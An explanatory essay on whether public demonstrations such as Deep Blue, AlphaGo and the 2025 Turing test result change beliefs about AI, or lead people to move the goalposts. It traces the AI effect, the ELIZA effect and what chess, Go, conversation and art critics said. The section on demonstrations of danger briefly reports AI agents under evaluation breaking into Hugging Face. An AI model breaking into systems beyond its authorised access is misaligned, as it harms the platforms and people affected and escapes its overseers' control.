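# Do AI capability demonstrations change public beliefs, or do people move the goalposts?

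## What could a demonstration change?

Since the first electronic computers, scientists and philosophers have named tasks they thought only a thinking being could do, and machines have gone on to do many of them. A capability demonstration is a public event or result showing that an AI system can do something many people doubted it could. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue provided one in 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo provided another in 2016. Chess had long been a proxy task, one that people treat as a sign of some broader ability, in this case general intelligence. When a machine masters a proxy task, people can change their beliefs about machines, concluding that they are becoming intelligent, or about the task, concluding that it was a poor proxy.

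### The Turing test result of 2025

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen "witnesses", one a person and one a machine, and both try to pass for the person. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported the first pass in this three-party form. The study recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games, in which interrogators had five minutes with both witnesses. When OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was told to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games. Without the persona, they picked it in 36%.

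People disagreed about what passing the Turing test meant. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the test measures human gullibility, and that fooling an untrained judge for a few minutes is very different from fooling a trained one for hours. He recalled Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its developer announced a historic milestone in 2014, but Marcus thought the chatbot contributed nothing of lasting value. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 wanted to retire the test, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. One of them, Sarah Dillon of Cambridge, argued that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.

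Four months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from the same result and reached the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They concluded, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Their evidence went beyond the Turing test. A summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the lower two. A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objected more to the question than to the answer, and complained that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

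The parties to this dispute mostly accept the 73% figure and agree that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person in a short chat. They disagree about what that is evidence of.

Sceptics move the goalposts when they replace a stated test of intelligence or danger with a harder one after a machine has passed it. The *Nature* comment makes a charge of this sort against hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". The charge does not apply to Marcus, who dismissed the Turing test in *The New Yorker* in 2014 and proposed a replacement then, eleven years before any machine passed. In 1995, the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had already called passing it a poor goal for the field. Showing that someone has moved the goalposts requires an earlier statement by that person. A group can appear to have moved them even if none of its members did, because those who once thought the test decisive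 may fall silent after a pass, while those who never thought so start getting invited to speak.

According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing was at first content with chess as a testbed. In 1949 two critics, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, pressed him to aim at mastery of language instead. They found chess unimpressive because it was bound by rules. Conversation was therefore the test that sceptics chose in 1949, but nobody at the Royal Society in 2025 had agreed to it.

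### Where the "AI effect" comes from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as essentially human, once machines have it. It is a broader idea than moving the goalposts, because it can happen without anyone having stated a test. According to Gonçalves, people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassify the task when a machine succeeds. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI systems, uses the term more narrowly, for tasks that stop being counted as AI problems after someone solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". Under that definition, reclassifying the task may be correct.

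Writers usually trace the idea to three people, whose words have changed in the retelling. In the *CV* on his website, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his remark to about 1970 and complains that he was misquoted. He said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", but the popular version is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". That version is a joke about a research field that never gets credit for finished work. Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another word for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to do.

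Pamela McCorduck, author of the AI history *Machines Who Think*, wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted on the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2016). In a later essay, she called the central issue "the social, not scientific, definition" of thinking. She also thought the dispute was dying out because the generation of intellectuals who had staked their identity on being clever had grown too old to press it with conviction.

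The third remark is from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, who said that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (Prospect, 2002) quotes him and gives the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI once it worked well enough to sell. The column also mentions moving conceptual goalposts and treats "the AI effect" as an existing name. None of the three remarks contains that phrase, and Tesler credits it only to unnamed "others", so it remains unclear who coined it.

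Brooks and Tesler offer different explanations, which could in principle be tested against each other. If understanding how a machine works makes it seem less intelligent, the effect should be strong for a chess program whose workings anyone can look up, and weaker for a large language model whose workings even its developers understand poorly. If people are defending human uniqueness, the effect should appear whenever a machine comes close to matching humans, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Turing had already stated the first idea in a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that an observer who has found out the rules of its behaviour will see less intelligence in it than one who has not.

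Arithmetic is a well-documented case. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone included numerical calculation in his 1938 tests of primary mental abilities. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), drawing on the work of Robert Sternberg and John Horn, reports that psychologists gave it less weight in intelligence tests as calculating machines spread. The paper adds a third explanation, that people reserve the word "intelligence" for what is both good and uncommon, so an ability that a cheap device gives to everybody no longer qualifies. People still valued correct sums but stopped treating them as a sign of a good mind.

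### The opposite error

People also make the opposite mistake, crediting simple programs with understanding they lack. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT ran experiments with between 1964 and 1967. ELIZA picked out keywords in what a user typed and answered with stock phrases in the style of a psychotherapist. Some users believed that it was analysing them and asked to be left alone with it. At a Royal Society meeting covered by Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Alan Kay recalled Weizenbaum's shock that so simple a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Gonçalves treats the ELIZA effect as the opposite of the AI effect.

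Because people can make either error, it isn't obvious which way a demonstration should move their beliefs. Someone who is impressed may have learned something or fallen for a trick, and someone who is unimpressed may be defensive or well informed. Turing seems to have seen this problem. He specified ordinary people as interrogators, and Gonçalves suggests that Turing did so partly because he expected experts to explain intelligence away.

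At the same meeting Marcus said that language models are "preying on the ELIZA effect". Jones and Bergen had tested a version of that claim by including ELIZA in their study, where it won 23% of its games. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, both playing the persona, did significantly better than ELIZA among students and among online participants, so a general readiness to see a mind in any chatbot cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73%. Marcus has a stronger case about the persona, because without it GPT-4.5 did not reliably beat ELIZA in either group. He also said that ELIZA beat ChatGPT "straight from the box", but the model it beat was the older GPT-4o, and the gap of two percentage points is too small to support the claim.

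Even ELIZA's 23% is hard to interpret. One interrogator mistook the real person for a machine, on the ground that a human would surely not be "this hostile", and chose ELIZA as the human with 87% confidence.

### Demonstrations of danger

A dangerous-capability demonstration shows that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. Researchers or a developer usually stage it, ideally without hurting anyone. A warning shot is an incident that causes limited harm but shows that much larger harm is possible. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

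Critics can discount a staged demonstration as artificial more easily than a real incident. But an incident has no controls, and people can blame it on one careless company. People can also move the goalposts. Someone who promised to worry once a model could do a certain thing may, after a model does it, say they will worry only if one does something worse.

### Five things that can move

Much confusion about whether demonstrations "change minds" comes from treating five separate things as one:

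- belief about capability: what a person thinks AI can do;
- the definition of intelligence: what a person is willing to call thinking, or essentially human;
- risk perception: how likely and how serious a person thinks a harm is;
- policy preference: what a person wants government to do;
- policy: what government does.

If someone reads about the 2025 Turing test result and believes it, her belief about AI capability has changed. She may still refuse to call the model intelligent. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes a dinner guest who was impressed by the new language models but asserted in the same conversation that they are clearly not intelligent. She may or may not conclude that chatbots posing as people will defraud more of her neighbours. If she does, she may come to support a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves, if she didn't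 already. Whether the law passes depends on a legislature, which may never learn her view.

Turing expected two of these to change together. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have altered enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. A machine passed his test about 25 years later than that, and within days people were still disputing that machines can think.

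Surveys about jobs show similar gaps further down the list. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey evidence, cites a May 2023 poll in which 64% of UK adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they create, while 14% were worried about their own current job. It also cites a study of 24 OECD countries by Busemeyer and Tober, which found that people who feared automation were more supportive of compensating workers who lose out, but no more supportive of social investment such as education and retraining.

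### What different studies can show

Researchers have three main ways to find out whether beliefs moved, and each is blind to something.

A repeated cross-section asks different people the same questions at different times, so it shows whether the public as a whole has shifted, but not how many individuals changed their minds. The same review reports that 18% of British adults were fairly or very worried about automation of their own type of work in 2019, and 28% were in early 2025. If the population itself stayed the same, the rise could mean that 10% of adults became worried and nobody stopped worrying. It could equally mean that all of the original 18% stopped worrying and a different 28% started, so that 46% changed their minds. The totals also don't show what caused the rise, since a great deal besides AI happened between 2019 and 2025.

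In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can see individual changes, including those that cancel out in the totals. They can also see whether the people who changed their views had previously doubted AI's abilities or had already been nervous about it. The cause remains uncertain, because someone who heard about a demonstration between surveys may also have lost a job. Some people also drop out, and answering questions about AI every few months may make participants think about it more.

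A randomised experiment can test whether a demonstration causes people to change their beliefs. Researchers show the demonstration to a random selection of participants and something else to the rest. With enough people, the average difference in their later answers is the effect of what they saw. However, the setting is artificial. Participants watch because someone asked them to, usually answer within minutes, and do not hear a critic like Marcus on the radio the next morning. The average can also hide the fact that some people's beliefs moved in opposite directions.

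A study's design also has to fit the question. Jones and Bergen assigned roles and machine opponents at random, so their experiment is a good test of which systems can pass for human, but it does not test belief change. Participants rated the intelligence of AI only in an exit survey, after eight rounds of play. Among online participants, but not students, these ratings were related to how accurately they had identified the human. Without a rating from before the first game, the study cannot show whether being fooled by a machine raised anyone's opinion of AI.

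Good tracking data are scarce. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and still listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. The great majority of the questions asked what people think about AI, and far fewer asked what they feel or do. The researchers warn that people's feelings and actions don't follow directly from what they think.

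## What was said about chess and Go before and after machines won?

Enough was written about chess and Go to compare what particular people said before a machine won with what they said afterwards. Some critics fit the usual story, treating chess as the summit of intelligence until Deep Blue won in 1997 and as mere calculation ever since. But many of the people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue had never accepted chess as a test of intelligence, and a few who had accepted it said openly that they had been wrong.

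### Chess before Deep Blue

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), he and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves.

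In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that possible continuations multiply too fast for a program to examine them all, so it needs rules for deciding which to ignore. According to Dreyfus, people don't use such rules. A player has a vague awareness of the whole board, which makes one area look weak or interesting, and only then starts "counting out" moves and replies. He also argued that a programmer could not define a term like "danger" piece by piece, because whether a rook is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program would either use crude definitions and play badly or get stuck in circular definitions.

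Dreyfus put chess and Go in the same class of activities. He thought digital computers could handle such activities only to a small extent, and that significant progress would need an entirely different sort of computer.

In 1967, Hubert Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and lost. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. The defeat did not contradict his 1965 statement about programs, which may well have been accurate at the time, but it made his deeper claim look more doubtful.

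In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat every human player, and answered no. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He called his answers personal opinions that might change. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even in 1979, though he admits this could be hindsight.

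Simon and Hofstadter both linked championship chess to thinking but made opposite forecasts. Simon expected a champion program soon because he believed machines were already starting to think, while Hofstadter expected none until machines could think about everything else as well. Neither expected a champion that could only play chess.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2, Horgan recounts in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Before the rematch in New York in May 1997, most experts expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He lost 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue's easy win in the second game shocked even its developers, Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World*.

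The way Deep Blue chose its moves explains much of what people said next. From the current position, it generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its replies to those, and so on for several moves ahead. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. The program then worked backwards, assuming that Kasparov would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and played the move that led to the best score under that assumption. This method is called minimax. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side produce roughly 1.5 million sequences. Deep Blue made the search manageable by discarding lines that could not affect its choice and by examining 200 million positions a second. The Washington Examiner calculated that, at three minutes a move, it evaluated 36 billion positions before an average move.

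This process does not look like reflection. Davis pointed out that the program could not define checkmate or state whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one.

"Brute force" is an incomplete description of Deep Blue, because its evaluation function contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. A commentator quoted in IBM's FAQ, which McCarty (1997) posted as *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, said Kasparov was "playing the ghosts of grandmasters past".

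### People who had made claims beforehand

Simon was the only one of the 1958 trio alive to see Deep Blue. He commented on it after the 1996 match, in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had been wrong about the date, and he had not understood that machines would reach the human level through brute force rather than a selective search like a grandmaster's. But he thought Deep Blue was selective enough to count, and said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." Simon was flexible about the goalposts too, though critics of AI are the ones usually accused of moving them. He had tried to build a program that imitated a grandmaster's thought, but he still counted Deep Blue as a success although it used a different method.

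Hofstadter told the same reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way one can fly without flapping wings. In 1979 he had grouped chess with music and literature as a creative endeavour. He now thought it less lofty than the other two, which in his view required a soul. He said he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

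This is the clearest case in the chess record of a person replacing a stated test with a harder one, and Hofstadter did so openly. He made the remark fifteen months before Kasparov's defeat, though people often quote it as a response to that defeat. At the time, Deep Blue had won one game and lost the match, and he credited a decade of progress by computers, not a single result. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used almost the same image for the opposite purpose. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about the machine and about aeroplanes, but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result, as "flying" does, or to a particular way of achieving it.

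Hofstadter's view of what chess requires hardly shifted again after 1996, but his forecast for machines in general changed later. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, complaining that the win taught nobody how Kasparov sees a board. In 2007 he conceded that he would not have predicted the champion's defeat by such a boring kind of program, but he still saw nothing in it resembling human thought. By 2017 he was worried. He told Quartz, in a *Q&A* (2017), that he had once pictured machine intelligence rising slowly towards the human level and flattening out below it, but that the victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo made him wonder whether it would pass that level and keep rising. He still did not call such systems intelligent, so asking him only about that would have missed the change in his forecast.

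After the 1996 match, the computer scientist McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. After the 1997 match he wrote that he and many others "have been proved wrong", and he criticised colleagues who were rushing to say that the machine only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as neurons are not. A grandmaster may work by comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. People call that insight because the right one "just occurs" to the player, but if a computer did the same thing, they would see it laboriously checking the list. McDermott himself called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because it was too narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

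Kasparov praised Deep Blue more after beating it in 1996 than after losing to it in 1997. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time in March 1996, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence and "a wonderful and extremely human move". He then learned that the machine had simply calculated the moves by which it would win the pawn back. In 1997 he suspected human help and asked to see the computer's logs, which IBM refused to hand over during the match. In 2010 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better. Pride may have contributed to the change, but he had also learned that his early admiration rested on a mistaken guess about how the machine had produced the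 move.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. A digital computer reached the top by the counting out that he had thought hopeless without human-style perception. He did not need a new test afterwards, however, because he had named one in 1965. The milestones he proposed then were flexible, informal abilities such as understanding language in context and recognising distorted patterns. He went on arguing the point for years, and in 2005 a debate appeared in print between Dennett and Dreyfus, *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*

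### People who had never accepted the test

Much of the scorn for Deep Blue came from people who had made no earlier claim that its success contradicted. The philosopher John Searle, who had long argued that machines cannot think, told the Times in 1996 that chess is mathematically trivial because both players can see everything that matters. He considered building a machine that plays chess better than people no more important than building a pocket calculator. That position can be disputed, but he did not adopt it because a machine had won. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, accepted that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly but denied that they would ever match their makers' intellects, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*.

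Others dismissed Deep Blue before the match ended. On 10 May 1997, with the match level and one game left, Hartston argued in *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step* that readers should ignore the machine because humans undervalue the really intelligent things they do. Gelernter, in *How Hard Is Chess*, reported that technology watchers already expected the machine to win soon, if not that week, so they learned little from the result.

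Davis, writing between the two matches, shows how a belief can become hard to change. He called Hofstadter's 1979 guess "thoroughly disproved" but "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. That win was fair evidence that abstraction helps. But Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame this ability too, so he counted a human win as support for his view while ruling out in advance that a machine win could count against it.

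Even IBM, which built the winning machine, published a list of common questions in which the short answer to "Does Deep Blue use artificial intelligence?" was no. On an academic mailing list, an AI researcher called this ridiculous, since few problems had belonged to AI for longer than chess, and begged people not to take the victory away. DeRose (1997), in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, written two days after the match ended, agreed but was resigned, because any domain in which AI succeeds becomes "no longer AI". IBM was probably not defending human uniqueness, and may have thought that customers would rather buy a fast computer than a thinking one. In August 1997 the editors introducing *The Implications of Deep Blue vs. Kasparov*, by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, noted IBM's reluctance to discuss the machine's "knowledge" skills in public.

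Daniel Dennett preferred a psychological explanation. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, he wrote that the calm response to the match is "Yes, but so what?", and that most people find it hard to sustain because they dislike the idea that their brains are machines made of protein. This may be true of some commentators, but not of McDermott, who was happy to think of the brain as a machine and still found Deep Blue too narrow to be called intelligent. A later section considers whether it was reasonable to give up on chess as a test.

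### Go becomes the next test

Asked about Deep Blue in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "new arbitrary measure" would replace chess and suggested a computer that plays Go, or one that can fill in a tax form without getting an audit. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Players have about 250 legal moves per turn, so two moves by each side give nearly four billion sequences, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Programmers also struggled to write an evaluation function that could tell who was ahead.

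In July 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. A computer did so less than nineteen years later. Hut was not an AI researcher, and his remark is famous mainly because it was so wrong. By 2016 specialists expected a shorter wait, but they were surprised too. Plaat (2020), recalling the period in *Learning to Play*, writes that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, attributes a similar estimate to DeepMind's own paper in *Nature*, though DeepMind had an obvious interest in stressing how early its win came.

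The paper, published on 27 January 2016, revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind retired it in 2017 after it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

AlphaGo also searched, but it used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006 that samples some continuations, skips most, and returns more often to those that turn out well. Minimax, by contrast, is meant to examine every move. One neural network guided AlphaGo's sampling by suggesting plausible moves, and another by estimating the chance of winning from a given position. The networks had learned from millions of moves in human games and then from games the program played against itself, without anyone specifying what a good position looks like.

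AlphaGo combined a learned sense of where to look with search, which weakened the objection that Deep Blue had won by brute force. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that chess and Go require "global intuition" along with detailed counting out, and AlphaGo's method is close to that. He seems to have been right about what the game requires but wrong that digital computers could not supply it. AlphaGo still used brute force, since the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, while its nearest rival used 32 processors. McDermott's 1997 objection still applied, because AlphaGo could not discuss its games either. Hofstadter made a similar point in 2017, saying that situations in the world "don't come framed" as a chess or Go game does.

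The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that people deny intelligence to machines because they understand how the machines work. If so, AlphaGo should have earned more credit than Deep Blue, because its workings were harder to understand. There are signs that it did. An editorial in *Nature* called AlphaGo an "intuitive" computer and compared such machines to oracles whose answers people would have to take on faith, because they could hardly check the working. IBM had refused to use the word "intelligence" for Deep Blue. The difference may have other causes, though, since the two events were nineteen years apart and different companies handled the publicity.

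### How Go players responded

Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone. Players learn as children to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalled that players were so shocked they thought the operator had made a mistake. Unlike Kasparov, Lee thought more highly of the machine after losing to it. He said in the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw that move, and that the program was surely creative. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even if he became number one again, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

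Minocher studied the wider community through 837 posts with "AlphaGo" in the title on the largely North American forum r/baduk, together with newsletters of the American Go Association, from 2016 to 2020. In January 2016, both amateurs and professionals doubted that the program had "mastered" Go, as *Nature* had announced, because they considered Lee, not Fan Hui, the real test. They accepted the result when AlphaGo later beat Lee, and the Korean Baduk Association awarded the program an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank.

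Posters on the Go forum also insisted that AlphaGo had not "solved" Go or settled how it should be played. One player complained that the game had lost its appeal, and another answered that chess engines had kept improving without reducing chess to a single best style. Many posters were more interested in whether the program could help them study endgames and review their own play. Minocher did not count how many posts took each view, and people who write on a Go forum are committed to the game. The study therefore shows a range of responses but not how common each was.

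Go players could not study with AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. In October 2017 the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that reproducing its successor, AlphaGo Zero, on his own computer would take about 1,700 years. Volunteers pooled their machines instead, and by February 2021 their open-source program, Leela Zero, had played more than 21 million games against itself.

Minocher cites a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, who examined 1.3 million moves by professionals and compared South Korean players who could consult Go programs with others who could not because they were doing military service. Only the players with access made better decisions, and they improved after open-source programs appeared, not after AlphaGo's victories. Silver says that professionals now study and copy the openings that AlphaGo Zero invented. The two accounts are compatible if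 players could copy surprising moves at once but needed to use a program to understand them. This evidence is about skill rather than opinion, but it suggests that people may learn less from a spectacular demonstration than from an ordinary tool they can use.

### Viewers and newspapers

*Us vs. Them* (2017), by Changhoon Oh and colleagues, is based on interviews with 22 people about the Lee Sedol match. The participants tacitly spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared it might become an existential threat. The interviews show that some viewers changed their idea of the machine rather than of the game, whereas the AI effect would predict that people would decide Go had never needed a mind. Twenty-two interviews cannot show how many Koreans felt this way, and fear during a week of man-against-machine publicity may fade.

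Curran, Sun and Hong (2020) compared Chinese and American press reports of the match in a content analysis, *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, and found that the Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. They attribute this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. They studied how journalists framed the match, and readers may have understood it differently.

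*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analyzed more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. It extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and three paid online workers rated each one for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for particular hopes and fears. "Chess" was among the keywords most closely tied to AI in 1995–1999. Some commentary in those years was apocalyptic, such as a Time column, *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*, that called Kasparov's loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining". But the share of articles about AI began to rise sharply only in late 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's victory and more than six before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so neither match can have set off the rise.

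Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. That increase is based on little data, since the collection contains only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker identified it. Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion, but any single newspaper is a weak proxy. The articles they studied also end two months after Lee's defeat, too soon to show whether AlphaGo had any lasting effect.

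## What was said about conversation, art, coding and mathematics?

Kasparov and Lee lost to machines in public, and nobody disputed the results. Conversation and art aren't scored, so a critic can accept everything a machine has produced and still deny that it understood or created anything. It is much harder to deny a machine's success in coding and mathematics, because code either works or fails and a computer can check a proof line by line.

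### Conversation

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Other people turned this prediction into a pass mark. The organisers of a 2014 contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it had fooled 33% of the judges, slightly more than the 30% that Turing's figure implies.

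In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, using a stricter standard than the one applied in 2014. Judges took the model for human 73% of the time when it was given a persona, which counted as a pass. Without a persona the rate was 36%, which did not count but would have been enough in 2014.

The main objections to the 2025 result are decades old. Geoffrey Jefferson, the surgeon who pressed Turing to take language seriously, said in a 1949 lecture that he would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Anyone persuaded by this thought experiment had no reason to be impressed by the 2025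 result.

Marcus had already complained about gullible judges in 2014, when he wrote about Goostman. He proposed a different test then, in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. His demand for hours of questioning also has a precedent. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The terms give each of three judges two hours with every candidate, so five-minute games do not settle the bet. None of these critics had accepted a short chat as decisive and later rejected it.

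Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about language models, at least in part, though his forecast moved much further than his opinion of their writing. In June 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had supplied a time when he and a colleague asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel. He called its answers "cluelessly clueless". In an interview released about a year later, after GPT-4 had come out, he said that some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse people before long. But that same month he published an essay in *The Atlantic* dismissing GPT-4's attempt to imitate his prose.

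### Art

Ada Lovelace stated the classic objection to machine creativity in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could process. A machine that composes music therefore does not contradict her, because her objection was about who deserves the credit. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what their teachers taught them.

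David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work in 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence. It broke a composer's scores into fragments, looked for patterns that recurred across several works, and recombined the fragments into new pieces in the same style. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by Cope's program in Bach's style, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Most listeners thought that Bach had written the program's piece and that the computer had written Larson's. Larson told *The New York Times* that he found it very disconcerting.

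In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter considered whether a program would ever write beautiful music and answered "Yes, but not soon", because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. By 2001, in *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, an essay on Cope's program, he admitted that some of its output had shaken him. He feared it meant that Chopin was shallower than he had thought, that music was, or that the human mind was. The first two conclusions would change his view of the task, and the third his view of what it is to be human. None of the three involves the program having feelings, so Hofstadter had given up his 1979 requirement, though unhappily.

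Cope also told the journalist Ryan Blitstein about a professor who heard music by Cope's later program, Emily Howell, at a concert where the notes did not mention a computer. The professor called it one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later, he heard a recording of the same music at a lecture about Emily Howell and said he could tell at once that a computer had written it because it had no heart or soul. This is a single anecdote, and Cope had more reason than anyone to resent the professor. A later section describes experiments that change only the label on a work of art.

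Image generators brought the argument to a much larger public. In August 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. He had named Midjourney on the entry, but the two judges said afterwards that they had not known it was an AI program. They said they would have given him the prize anyway. Many artists online were furious, and some called the entry cheating. Eight months later the photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image and refused the prize. He objected to the picture's category rather than its quality, saying that AI images are not photography and should compete separately.

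When Allen applied to register the copyright, he told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts to get the image he wanted. The Office refused in September 2023 because the law protects human authorship and Allen had not disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. It considered neither Midjourney nor Allen the author of that part. Lovelace would presumably have credited Allen, since he gave the machine its instructions.

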